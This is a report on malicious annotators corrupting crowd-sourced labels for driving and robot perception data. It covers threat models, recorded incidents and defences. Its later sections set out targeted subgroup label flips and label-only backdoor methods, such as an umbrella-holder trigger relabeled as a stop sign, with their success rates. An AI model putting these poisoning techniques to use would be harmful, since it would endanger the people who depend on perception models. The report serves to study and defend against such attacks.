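# Malicious annotators and label manipulation in crowd-sourced labeling of perception data

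## How a crowd labels perception data, and which annotators are malicious

The perception system of a car or robot turns camera images and laser scans into a description of what is nearby, such as a cyclist ahead or a stop sign on the right. Most such systems learn from recorded images that people have labeled by marking what each one shows. A training program adjusts a model until its output agrees with these labels. A dataset can need millions of labels, and the organisations that build datasets often buy them from a crowd, a large and loosely supervised group of paid workers they have never met.

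In label manipulation, a worker knows the right answer but gives a wrong one to corrupt the dataset or the model trained on it. This is different from the mistakes that a good deal of research deals with. Someone who labels street scenes can manipulate the data in two ways. They can flip a class label, for instance by calling a stop sign a speed-limit sign, or they can edit a box, by drawing the rectangle around a pedestrian too small or in the wrong place, or by leaving it out. How much of this reaches the finished dataset depends on how many workers collude and how the labels are checked before training.

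### From photograph to training label

The requester, meaning the organisation that orders the labels and trains a model on them, begins by writing instructions for annotators. If a frame from a car's front camera shows a stop sign half behind a branch and someone on a scooter, annotators need to know whether to box only the visible half of the sign or guess at the rest, and whether the person on the scooter counts as a pedestrian. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. One of them, an annotation specialist, complained of guidelines 140 pages long. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), based on the same interviews, describes firms that keep the guidelines under version control and revise them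 as annotators run into unforeseen cases. Even so, one interviewee could not trace which version of the rules had caused which problem.

An annotator is a person, or an account posing as one, who assigns labels for pay. Some requesters screen annotators with a qualification test of a few practice images. Others rely on the worker's past record, which is a weaker filter than it looks. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on the discussion site Reddit, admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Several prolific workers still labeled the posts without reading them. *Brexit Means Brexit* attributes this to requesters seldom rejecting work because they fear bad reviews, so careless workers can easily keep a high approval rate.

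Software then cuts the photograph into items, an item being one unit of labeling work such as a whole image or a single object in it, and sends each item to one or more annotators. The number who label the same item independently is the redundancy, written k. For our stop sign, suppose k = 3. Each of the three draws a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the object, and picks a class label from a list: stop sign, speed-limit sign, other. (Driving datasets hold richer labels too. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists outlines of objects and arrows for their velocity.)

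Class labels either match or they don't. Boxes almost never match exactly, so people compare them by intersection over union, or IoU, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If one annotator draws a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and another draws the same box 10 pixels further right, the boxes share 4,500 of the 5,500 square pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.82. A requester has to choose the IoU below which two boxes count as a disagreement, and any tolerance leaves room for a box that is wrong on purpose.

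Gold questions, which are items whose answers the requester already knows, are mixed in with the real work. An annotator who misses too many of them loses the job. An aggregation rule then combines several annotators' answers into one final label. The simplest rule takes the majority answer, while more elaborate ones estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the answers accordingly.

Finally, a reviewer checks a sample of the results. Several of the European interviewees said that checking everything costs too much. The sample can be small, and a quality expert told Saeeda and colleagues that manual checks fell from 10% to 5% under deadline pressure. If reviewers choose labels at random, that cut halves the chance that any given wrong label is checked. The requester then receives the labels, trains a model on most of them and keeps some back to test it.

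### Marketplaces, vendors and machine-made labels

Who the annotators are depends on how the requester buys labels. On an open marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, the requester posts small tasks at a set price, and workers choose which ones to do. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) points out that the requester has no control over the quality of these workers. Often the requester cannot tell where they came from either. *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase et al., 2015) reports on a survey posted on CrowdFlower, which passed the job on to other sites. Half of the 1,000 respondents came through just one of those sites.

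The alternative is a managed vendor, a firm that recruits, trains and supervises annotators and sells the finished labels. In the European interviews, car manufacturers sit at the top of a chain of suppliers, with the annotation firm a tier or two below, and parts of the instructions can be lost or changed on the way down. A vendor can assign tasks instead of letting workers choose, and it can watch one person's work over months. But its workforce may still be large, unstable or little known to it. Interviewees described low pay, high turnover and dependence on non-specialists. Scale AI, an American vendor, ran much of its labeling through a subsidiary, Remotasks. According to an investor's profile by Contrary Research, that workforce is 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela, and Scale's customers include Toyota and General Motors. A workforce that large is a crowd even though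 a vendor manages it.

Humans now label a smaller share of driving data than they used to. In *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026) describe a split in the field between training and test data. They consider human labeling prohibitively expensive for training data at the scale of a whole vehicle fleet, and automatic labeling the only workable choice. They still want people to label the smaller sets that test a finished model. In their own dataset family, software proposes labels for traffic signs and humans verify them, while humans draw the lanes and work out which traffic light governs which lane, with help from software. *DriveFoundry* (2026) divides the work similarly. Rules and models label what they can label reliably. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, provisionally labels the ambiguous remainder, and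 humans review the result.

*CARD* (2026), a dataset of potholes and speed bumps, combines hand-drawn boxes with boxes proposed by a detector. After a manual search of all frames for visible irregularities, annotators drew boxes on a random 40% of the frames that had them. The team trained the detector on 70% of these hand-labeled frames and used it to propose boxes for the remaining 60% of frames with irregularities.

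This shift leaves malicious annotators fewer labels to falsify, since large parts of the training data no longer pass through a crowd, but the labels that people still make matter more. In a scheme like the one for potholes, 28% of the frames train the detector that then proposes boxes for 60%, so a consistent falsehood in the first group could spread to the second. (*CARD* did not test this; it is an inference from the design.) Human labels are also concentrated in the test sets, which are used to evaluate everything else. A worker whose job is to correct machine-made labels can also do damage by leaving errors in place. One interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators "over-trusted tool outputs" and accepted the machine's labels, and a worker who left errors in place on purpose would look the same.

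### Who counts as malicious

The research literature uses the word "malicious" loosely, which inflates counts of malicious annotators. *Brexit Means Brexit* applied it to workers who labeled without reading. Agreement among annotators in the first two batches of 1,000 posts was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected 0.7975. The study then flagged as malicious every worker whose score fell below a cut-off, on a measure that near-random labeling lowers. By the study's own description, these workers wanted "to maximise throughput while minimising effort", and they had no interest in what the dataset said about Brexit.

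Gadiraju and colleagues define malicious workers as people with ulterior motives that deviate from what the requester instructed and expected, which includes lazy workers as well as hostile ones. They separately define an untrustworthy worker as one who gets at least one simple attention check wrong, and they note that such a worker need not be malicious. In their survey, which paid 20 cents, 432 of the 1,000 respondents failed at least one of two such checks. This is a high failure rate, but it does not measure the share of saboteurs in a crowd.

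The term "malicious annotator" is more useful if defined more narrowly, as someone who deliberately gives wrong labels in order to change the dataset or the model trained on it. A spammer answers carelessly or at random to get paid for less effort, and doesn't aim to corrupt any particular label. An honest but biased worker consistently makes the same kind of error, such as calling every red sign a stop sign. An unskilled worker tries to label correctly but often fails.

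Can a requester read these differences off the answers? Raykar and Yu supply the mathematics for a question with two possible answers, such as "is this a stop sign?". They describe each annotator by two rates. Sensitivity, α, is the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes. Specificity, β, is the probability of answering no when the truth is no. A spammer's answer has nothing to do with the truth, so the probability of a yes is the same in both cases: α = 1 − β, or

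α + β − 1 = 0.

Good annotators have a value of α + β − 1 above zero. Raykar and Yu call an annotator malicious when the value is below zero, because someone who is wrong more often than a coin toss must be reversing answers. Their spammer score is the square of this value, (α + β − 1)², which runs from 0 for a pure spammer to 1 for a perfect annotator. With more than two classes, a grid with one row for each true class replaces the two rates, and a spammer's rows are all the same.

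Because of the squaring, an annotator who always lies scores as high as one who always tells the truth. This is right, since the requester can reverse the lies once the pattern is clear. The table covers six hypothetical annotators. The last one sees 1,000 signs, half of them stop signs, and falsifies the labels of ten stop signs but labels the rest correctly.

| Annotator | α | β | α + β − 1 | Spammer score |
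|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and honest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Honest, unskilled | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Honest, biased towards "stop sign" | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Spammer, says "stop sign" 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Malicious, flips almost everything | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.81 |
| Malicious, falsifies ten chosen signs | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

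The most dangerous annotators lie only about chosen items, so they can still score very well. Raykar and Yu acknowledge that their model assumes α and β are the same for every item, and these annotators violate that assumption. The negative region of Raykar and Yu's chart therefore catches one crude kind of malice but misses this more careful kind. Error rates are at best indirect evidence of malice, because malice depends on intention.

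An annotator is malicious if they know a label is wrong and need it to get into the dataset to achieve their aim. The second condition distinguishes malicious annotators from spammers. If the requester secretly discarded all of a worker's labels but still paid in full, a spammer who only wants the money would be happy, but a malicious annotator would have failed.

A worker who copies a colleague's answers to save time is spamming, because the copier does not know whether the answers are right and would not care if they were discarded. Copying can do more damage than ordinary spam. If one of three workers labeling a stop sign copies another, the requester believes that three people looked at the sign when only two did, and any mistake by the copied worker gets two of the three votes. If the copied worker is malicious, the copier unknowingly doubles the votes for the malicious label.

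A worker who follows a wrong instruction is honest, even if they suspect it is wrong. Such cases are common. One interviewee in the European study recalled a class list from the United States that had no entry for trams. Another described whole subsets of mislabeled objects, such as red cars, and thought supervisors might have read the rules differently. In the data, these errors look very much like an organised attack, because many annotators give the same wrong answer about the same kind of object. An investigator who relies on the pattern alone will sometimes accuse honest workers.

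Protest over pay is the hardest of these cases to classify. Some workers respond to a low rate by taking less care, which makes them spammers. But a worker who deliberately labels vans as pedestrians, to teach the requester a lesson by making the dataset useless, meets both parts of the definition. The protest fails if the labels never reach the dataset. The motive may be sympathetic, but for the security of the data it still counts as malice.

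An annotator motivated by money can still be malicious, for example by accepting a third party's payment to mislabel, since the payment is for the falsehood. *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015) describes the closest experiment to this. Crowd workers were hired through one task to attack another by passing on potentially sensitive information from it. Roughly a third agreed, and higher pay doubled the number. Some people who would pass on information might refuse to falsify a label, but the result makes it hard to assume that ordinary workers would turn down payment to mislabel.

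### The threat model

In security research, a threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and power. A claim that a defence works is unclear unless it specifies the threat model.

An untargeted attacker, such as the protester, wants to make the dataset worse in general. A targeted attacker wants particular errors, such as stop signs that the finished model misclassifies, and prefers everything else to be right. The target items are those whose final labels this attacker wants to change. The attacker can label all other items correctly, and has good reason to, because correct answers build a reputation for reliability. This report calls that practice disguise.

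Attackers differ in how much they know. The least informed annotators see only the items in their own queue and don't know what others answered or how the requester will combine the answers. Annotators who talk to each other know more and may recognise gold questions; *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes attackers who identify gold questions and behave well on them. The most informed attacker knows every answer and the exact aggregation rule. Few real annotators could know this much, but a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones. Vendors' secrecy is unreliable. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents, totalling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals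 for Google's projects. Some of the files were editable, which would let an outsider tamper with the instructions, but attacks on the requester's documents fall outside the model used here.

An attacker's influence depends mostly on how many annotators they control. If the attacker controls m of the N annotators in the pool, the malicious share is f = m/N. When the requester assigns work at random with redundancy k, each item receives on average k × f malicious answers. If f = 0.1 and k = 3, that is 0.3 malicious answers per item, so most items receive none. On an open marketplace, workers choose their own tasks. If a group chooses the same ones, its share of the votes on those items can be far larger than its share of the pool. One person may also control several of the m annotators. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* distinguishes individuals who answer at random for money from Sybil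 fraud (duplicate accounts), in which someone creates many worker accounts that then compete for tasks.

Annotators receive images and return labels, but they cannot alter the pixels. Much of the research on poisoned training data assumes an attacker who can, for instance by adding to an image a small pattern that later acts as a trigger. These results overstate what an annotator can do unless changing the labels alone has the same effect.

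### What is on record

The best-known scandal in commercial annotation concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a report by Inc. magazine based on internal Scale documents. According to the report, contractors submitted large amounts of gibberish, incorrect information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024 to "Bulba Experts", a programme meant to employ people with relevant degrees to help train Google's AI systems. A former queue manager said that there were no background checks, and that the department which allocated workers had once "dumped 800 spammers" on a single team. Many spammers were paid, and some whom Scale removed came back behind a disguised internet address. Supervisors resorted to crude measures such as blocking contractors from entire countries. A Scale spokesperson called the story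 full of inaccuracies and said that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

Even if every detail of Landymore's account is right, the contractors were after money, and nothing in it suggests that anyone wanted Google's models to learn something false. The work also involved text, not perception data. The episode is still relevant to the size of f. A vendor that could not keep 800 careless accounts out of one team would have had trouble keeping out 800 coordinated ones, whose owners would have taken care to write well.

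AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* looks at how people obtain such accounts. Outlier, another Scale platform, pays according to the worker's country, so a European or American account is worth more than a Kenyan or Indian one. In Facebook and WhatsApp groups, people therefore buy, sell and rent accounts that have already passed the identity check. Two reporters posed as a Spaniard and a Romanian to take part in the trade. One trader, who wanted to borrow the "Spaniard's" identity papers, claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work. The manager of a team in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. When the reporters tried to buy an account for 70 dollars, the seller took the money, then another 30 dollars, asked for 50 more and never delivered. The traders' figures deserve some suspicion, since several of these people make their living by deception.

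The motive is again pay. A man who rents accounts from their owners told the reporters that the quality of the work mattered because poor work gets an account suspended. Such a worker therefore has a strong reason to label correctly. The investigation establishes that one account does not mean one person, and that the name on it may belong to someone who has never labeled anything. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts, and the 40 blocked accounts suggest that this is at least partly true. An attacker could still use the trade to get duplicate accounts easily.

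A crowdsourced project was deliberately sabotaged during the DARPA Shredder Challenge of 2011. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $50,000 to the first team that could reassemble five shredded documents from pictures of the pieces. A team centered at the University of California San Diego opened its virtual puzzle board to anyone, attracted more than 3,600 users and finished the first three documents in four days. Then, on three successive nights, someone scattered the assembled pieces and piled them on top of each other. The team had to restore a saved copy twice. It blocked accounts and then network addresses, limited every user to one move every 30 seconds and made registration compulsory, but none of these measures helped. An anonymous email boasted of many helpers from the message board 4chan.

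*High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPa Challenge* reports that Nicolas Stefanovitch, a data scientist, later spent six months on a log of more than 300,000 entries and traced nearly all the destruction to two people. They had undone the crowd's work in about 1% of the moves and 2% of the time it had taken to build. The article's reporter then found the main attacker, a software engineer and rival contestant whom he calls Adam. Adam had asked a visiting friend to join in. He thought sabotage was a fair part of the exercise, since a real enemy would not want the documents reassembled, and he admitted he had also done it for fun. After the attacks, the crowd worked about two thirds as efficiently as before and took nearly ten times as long to recover from setbacks, and no productive newcomer joined.

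Adam meets both parts of the definition: he knew the pieces were in the wrong place, and he needed them to stay there. However, an annotator can't do as much damage with as little effort. Any user of the puzzle board could undo everyone's work at once, whereas an annotator handles only the items in his or her queue and usually cannot see or erase other people's answers. Two other findings apply better to labeling. A determined person kept returning under new accounts for as long as he wanted. And when Stefanovitch searched for saboteurs by their behaviour, he said, most of the people who looked like attackers were not, and many of these honest users were moving pieces quickly to repair the damage.

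An earlier DARPA contest comes closer to false labeling. In 2009, teams had to locate large balloons across the United States, and the winning team, from MIT, relied on sightings from the public. Only 30 to 40 of the more than 200 sightings were accurate, and some of the fakes came with carefully doctored photographs. Manuel Cebrian, who took part in both contests, later worked with a game theorist to study why this happens and concluded that in a competitive contest it is rational for everyone to attack. Paid annotators mostly lack that incentive because they do not gain when the requester loses, though a rival company or a hostile state might.

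All of these cases lie outside perception data. Within it, the European interviews give the fullest account of what goes wrong. Saeeda and colleagues sort the errors into 18 recurring types, including wrong classes, bad boxes, vague instructions and too little review. None of the 18 is deliberate, but this is weak evidence that sabotage doesn't happen. The researchers dropped from the main list anything that came up three times or fewer, and people can report only the sabotage they have noticed.

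If a malicious annotator shifted a box by half a metre, the change might well go unnoticed, because honest errors can be several times as large. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined boxes in two public driving datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one, and found some misplaced by as much as 2.5 metres. These errors were unintentional. A laser scanner takes a short time to sweep the scene, and the annotation had not allowed for how far a fast vehicle moves during the sweep. The datasets were widely used, yet according to the paper nobody had discovered the errors before.

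## Targeted flips of class labels

If an annotator's false labels pass every check and enter the training set, the harm they do depends less on how many there are than on which items are mislabelled. A thousand wrong labels scattered over a large dataset may barely affect the trained model, while the same number on one kind of object can stop the model from recognising it.

### Random, class-wide and subgroup flips

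Random label flips affect items anywhere in the dataset. Class-wide flips target one class, such as stop signs, and usually relabel them all as the same wrong class, such as speed-limit signs. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), random flips are meant to lower accuracy across all classes, whereas an attacker who flips a single class wants the model to fail on that class without losing much accuracy elsewhere. Subgroup flips affect only members of a class that share a visible property, such as stop signs with stickers on them.

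Suppose a dataset has 10,000 stop signs, 500 of which have stickers. An attacker who flips the labels of 500 randomly chosen stop signs makes 5% of the class's labels wrong. If the attacker flips the labels of the 500 stickered signs instead, every label in that subgroup is wrong.

To see why this matters, consider a group of images so alike that a network gives them all the same answer. Training adjusts the network's predicted probabilities to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. For a group with one shared answer, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the shares of the labels in the group. The network's top answer is then the group's most common label. Let r be the share of wrong labels in the group and C the number of classes. If the errors are spread evenly over the C − 1 wrong classes, the correct label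 stays the most common as long as

1 − r > r / (C − 1), or equivalently r < (C − 1) / C.

With ten classes, errors scattered evenly across the nine wrong classes must exceed 90% of a group's labels before any wrong class outnumbers the correct one, but errors that all use the same wrong class need only exceed 50%. For example, in a group of 400 images with 20% scattered errors, 320 labels are correct and each wrong class gets about nine. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) build on the same idea in a theorem for two classes, which shows that a learner that chooses a label for each subgroup separately must choose the wrong one once an attacker has flipped more than half of that subgroup's labels.

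Real networks treat similar images less uniformly. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that deep networks can fit completely random labels with no training errors and then fail on new images. A network with that much capacity can memorise a scattered error as specific to one image, so the error has little effect on how it labels others. Consistent errors share a visual pattern, so the network tends to give the wrong label to new images with that pattern.

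Scattered errors do reduce accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measured the effect on two sets of small grey images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). With 20% of the labels flipped, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost 7 points of accuracy on the digits. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.7 points on the clothes. Neither model is a neural network, but these are small losses for an attacker who has to falsify a fifth of a dataset.

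### Four hundred labels in twenty thousand

In a hypothetical dataset of 20,000 images, each showing a single road user, 400 show someone in a wheelchair. If malicious annotators get all 400 labeled "cyclist" despite any vote or check the requester applies, only 2% of the dataset's labels are wrong.

Suppose wheelchair users make up 2% of the data, and a model trained on correct labels classifies 85% of them and 95% of everything else correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 85% = 94.8%. After the attack, it classifies no wheelchair users correctly, and overall accuracy falls by 1.7 points to 0.98 × 95% = 93.1%. As long as the attack affects only wheelchair users, the loss cannot exceed two points, their share of the data.

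Dahme (2026) states the same bound in *Poisoned Acoustics* but slightly overstates its consequence in concluding that attacks on rare classes are invisible to anyone who monitors only overall accuracy. When Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained one network three times on the same flipped labels, its accuracy varied by only about 0.35 points, so a careful tester could notice a fall of 1.7 points. The requester's lack of a correctly labeled copy of the dataset protects the attacker better, because without one the requester has no 94.8% figure to compare with the 93.1%.

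The damage can also spread outside the targeted group. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy on images outside the group fell by about 1.3 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of thumbnail photographs in ten classes. In the wheelchair example, a drop of that size would lower overall accuracy nearly as much as misclassifying the whole group.

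If the test labels are correct, a table of accuracy by class would expose the attack, because accuracy for the wheelchair class would be zero. But if the same annotators also flipped the test labels, the model's answer "cyclist" would match the test label, and measured accuracy might not fall. The table also helps only with groups that have their own row. Stop signs with stickers are counted with all other stop signs unless someone has recorded the stickers.

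A classifier trained on these labels will certainly fail to learn the wheelchair user class, because it has no examples of it. If the 400 had belonged to a larger class such as "pedestrian", thousands of correctly labeled pedestrians would have counteracted the flipped labels, and only an experiment could show which had the greater effect.

### How the damage grows with the dose

Researchers have measured the middle of the scale better than its ends. Jagielski and colleagues used a network's internal features to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into 100 clusters of similar images. They then added mislabeled images to a cluster, rather than flipping existing labels, until 33%, 50% or 67% of its labels were wrong. At those three levels, the five worst-hit clusters lost 29, 62 and 63 percentage points of accuracy. An average attack added about 180 mislabeled images to a training set with 25,000 correctly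 labeled ones.

These figures describe the attacker's best cases, five clusters out of a hundred, chosen after the results were known. The attacker also had to know how the victim's network groups images. When Jagielski and colleagues took the clusters from a different network, the five worst-hit lost only about 16 points at every dose. Another of their tests, on photographs of faces, is closer to the case of an annotator who picks targets by eye. They defined groups by recorded age and race and retrained only the last layer of the network. The five worst-hit groups lost 9, 14 and 19 points.

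Gupta and colleagues flipped existing labels in 1,626 separate experiments. When they flipped 67% of the labels in a subgroup that made up 3% of the data, the subgroup lost up to about 80 points in a table of personal records, 35 in a set of internet comments and 25 in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. They suspect the losses differ because the model can tell some subgroups apart more easily than others. The table has columns for sex and education, whereas the network has to work out hair colour and age from the pixels of the portraits. If they are right, a visually distinctive object is a better target than a subtle variant of a common one.

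Of the three experiments, Dahme's flipped the smallest share of labels and had the greatest reported damage. Dahme trained a network on the sounds of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne and relabeled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the data but 26% of the trucks in the training set. The resulting model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars. I would not put much weight on this number, given the paper's own figures.

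Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a model that always predicted "car" would score almost as well as Dahme's clean model, which scored 87.6%. Overall accuracy was the same before and after the attack. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, an attack that made it misclassify them should have lowered overall accuracy by about two percentage points.

| Wrong labels in the group | Data and group | Damage to the group |
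|---|---|---|
| 26% | Roadside sound, trucks | 96% of trucks called cars |
| 33% | CIFAR-10, five worst-hit clusters | 29 points lost |
| 50% | CIFAR-10, five worst-hit clusters | 62 points lost |
| 67% | CIFAR-10, five worst-hit clusters | 63 points lost |
| 67% | CelebA portraits, subgroup of 3% | up to about 25 points lost |
| 67% | Personal records, subgroup of 3% | up to about 80 points lost |

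None of these experiments tested a flip rate as low as 5% of a group's labels. The majority argument predicts little damage at that rate, since 95% of the labels are still correct. If all of a class's labels are flipped, the model is certain to fail on that class. The effect of flipping all the labels of a subgroup inside a larger class is less clear, because none of the subgroups that Jagielski and colleagues attacked fell to zero accuracy, even with 67% wrong labels.

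Small subgroups can be hard to corrupt. The smallest ones that Gupta and colleagues attacked lost only 4 points on average in the comments and 9 in the portraits, even at higher doses. These groups are too small for the network to learn a separate rule for them, so it treats them like their correctly labeled neighbors. This is the best objection to the wheelchair example if the 400 images are only a small part of a bigger class. The damage also depends heavily on the model. On one subgroup of 314 comments, the smallest language model lost 2 points and a larger one lost 82. Bigger models were generally hurt more across the three datasets, so increasing model size probably won't reduce the problem.

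The evidence on group size is mixed, though. In linear models, *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) found that mislabeled examples could reduce accuracy on one cluster to 2.8%, and that the attack weakened as the target group grew. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) offers a better predictor than size. It measures how much worse a model that gets the subgroup wrong fits the data than the clean model does. When the difference is small, a few wrong labels are enough to make training produce the model that gets the subgroup wrong.

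### Backdoors made of labels alone

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in the image, and then outputs the label the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels, but an annotator cannot edit the images. Label-only attacks instead use something the images already contain as the trigger and change only the labels.

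Kangjie Chen and colleagues presented an early attack of this kind, the "clean-image backdoor", in 2023. It works on images that have several labels, and its trigger is a particular combination of objects. When that combination appears, the model misses an object, reports one that isn't there, or misidentifies one.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, extended the idea to images with a single label and to a trigger of the attacker's choice. Their method, FLIP, begins with a model that has a conventional backdoor. It then looks for wrong labels that would steer a network trained on untouched images along nearly the same path. Their trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. The success rate, meaning the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's class, rose steeply with the number of flips on CIFAR-10:

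| Labels flipped | Success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 92.4% |
| 0.3% | 12.4% | 92.3% |
| 0.6% | 54.9% | 92.1% |
| 1% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| 2% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| 3% | 99.8% | 89.9% |

Choosing truck images at random and relabeling them as the attacker's class took about ten times as many flips, so the attack needs few flips mainly because of how it chooses images. Dey and Islam repeated the attack at 3% and got success rates of 99.7% for turning trucks into deer and 94.7% for turning dogs into cats. With a second trigger, a small patch, they got only 32%, compared with the published 99.9%, but they put the patch in one corner of the image, whereas Jha and colleagues had used all four.

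Dey and Islam also found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on trucks, although their method does not require this. That is 26% of the 5,000 trucks in the training set, the same share as in the roadside recordings, but accuracy on clean images fell by only about three points. Trucks are a tenth of the test images, so even if the whole loss fell on them, the model still recognised most trucks in images without the trigger. A model can therefore still recognise most of a class when a quarter of that class's training labels are wrong, which is another reason to doubt that the roadside result is typical.

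FLIP is hard for a crowd worker to carry out. The attacker needs to see much of the training data and control the labels of specific images. Someone must also add the wave pattern to the picture after the camera has taken it. FLIP's success rate dropped to 20% when the attacker had access to only 10% of CIFAR-10, according to *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

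GCB, the less demanding attack that Xu and colleagues propose, searches the images for a natural variation, such as background colour, that a network can learn easily and that is only weakly related to the class. It then relabels the images that show the variation most strongly. On CIFAR-10, with access to 10% of the data, it still succeeded 90% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.15 points. On GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs, it succeeded more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most one point. At test time, a separate network has to redraw the image to add the variation, so an attacker on the road would again need access to the image between camera and model.

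Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, removed that obstacle. They attacked object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a scene, using a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. In COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they relabeled such people as stop signs in 1,779 of 118,287 images. In another version they deleted the person's label, which is a box edit rather than a class flip. They then used a phone to film people with umbrellas and left the footage unedited. The detectors made the intended mistake in 95% to nearly 100% of the frames, depending on the attack and the set of videos. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell by at most 0.9 points on ordinary images.

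| Attack and data | Labels changed | Success rate | Loss on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-image backdoor, PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) | 5% | 85–88% | about 2 points overall, 20 on the attacked class |
| FLIP, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 99.8% | 2.5 points |
| GCB, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | under 0.5 points |
| GCB, GTSRB | 1% | over 90% | at most 1 point |
| CIS-BA, COCO | 1.5% of images | 95–99.7% | at most 0.9 points |

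The umbrella attack is the one a crowd could most plausibly copy, because annotators can recognise the trigger by eye. But Zhao and colleagues relabeled every person and umbrella that matched their rule. Annotators who handle a tenth of the images would leave the rest correctly labeled, and by the majority argument, a model would then probably learn the correct labels. The videos also featured only a few people and umbrellas.

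CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are small classification datasets. GTSRB comes closest to driving, but each image is cropped to one sign, so the network never has to locate the sign in a street scene. None of these teams attacked a model trained on full driving scenes.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

Many training methods tolerate wrong labels, but most of them rely on the errors being scattered. Some give less weight to images whose recorded labels the model fits poorly. Others use bootstrapping, which replaces the recorded label with a blend of that label and the model's current prediction. Both approaches work well when the model learns the true pattern first, so that the errors stand out. If the errors also form a pattern, the model learns that pattern too, and bootstrapping reinforces the errors.

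Xu and colleagues tried five such methods against GCB, including bootstrapping and the widely used DivideMix, but none was effective. They attribute the failure to the labels being consistently misleading, whereas the methods are designed for random noise. GCB is a fair test for targeted flips because its flips are concentrated on a shared feature. Nine defences designed against backdoors did little better on average, leaving GCB with a success rate of 87% and FLIP with 53%. MSPC, one of the nine, cut these rates to 24% and 17%.

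Discarding the images that a model fits badly before retraining also removes many correctly labeled ones. To catch 90% of FLIP's flips by their training loss, Dey and Islam would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labeled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack, out of 50,000. They did much better with a kind of label audit that judged each label against features from a network that had never seen the labels. Retraining on the remaining images cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks, but left it at about 24% for three other pairs of classes. In the truck and dog attacks, at most 28% of the attacked class was mislabeled, so a clear majority of its labels were still correct.

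Jagielski and colleagues tested two defences on groups with larger shares of wrong labels. TRIM repeatedly drops the training examples that the model fits worst, and SEVER drops those that would change the model most in an unusual direction. The table shows their results averaged over four groups of faces.

| Wrong labels in the group | Points lost, no defence | With TRIM | With SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
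| 33% | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 67% | 33 | 12 | 18 |

Both help, but unevenly. At the highest dose, TRIM undid a loss of 48 points in one group and made a loss of 24 slightly worse in another. On average it did better at 67% than at 50%, although one would expect it to fail once wrong labels are in the majority, because the correct ones then fit worst. Four groups are too few to settle the question.

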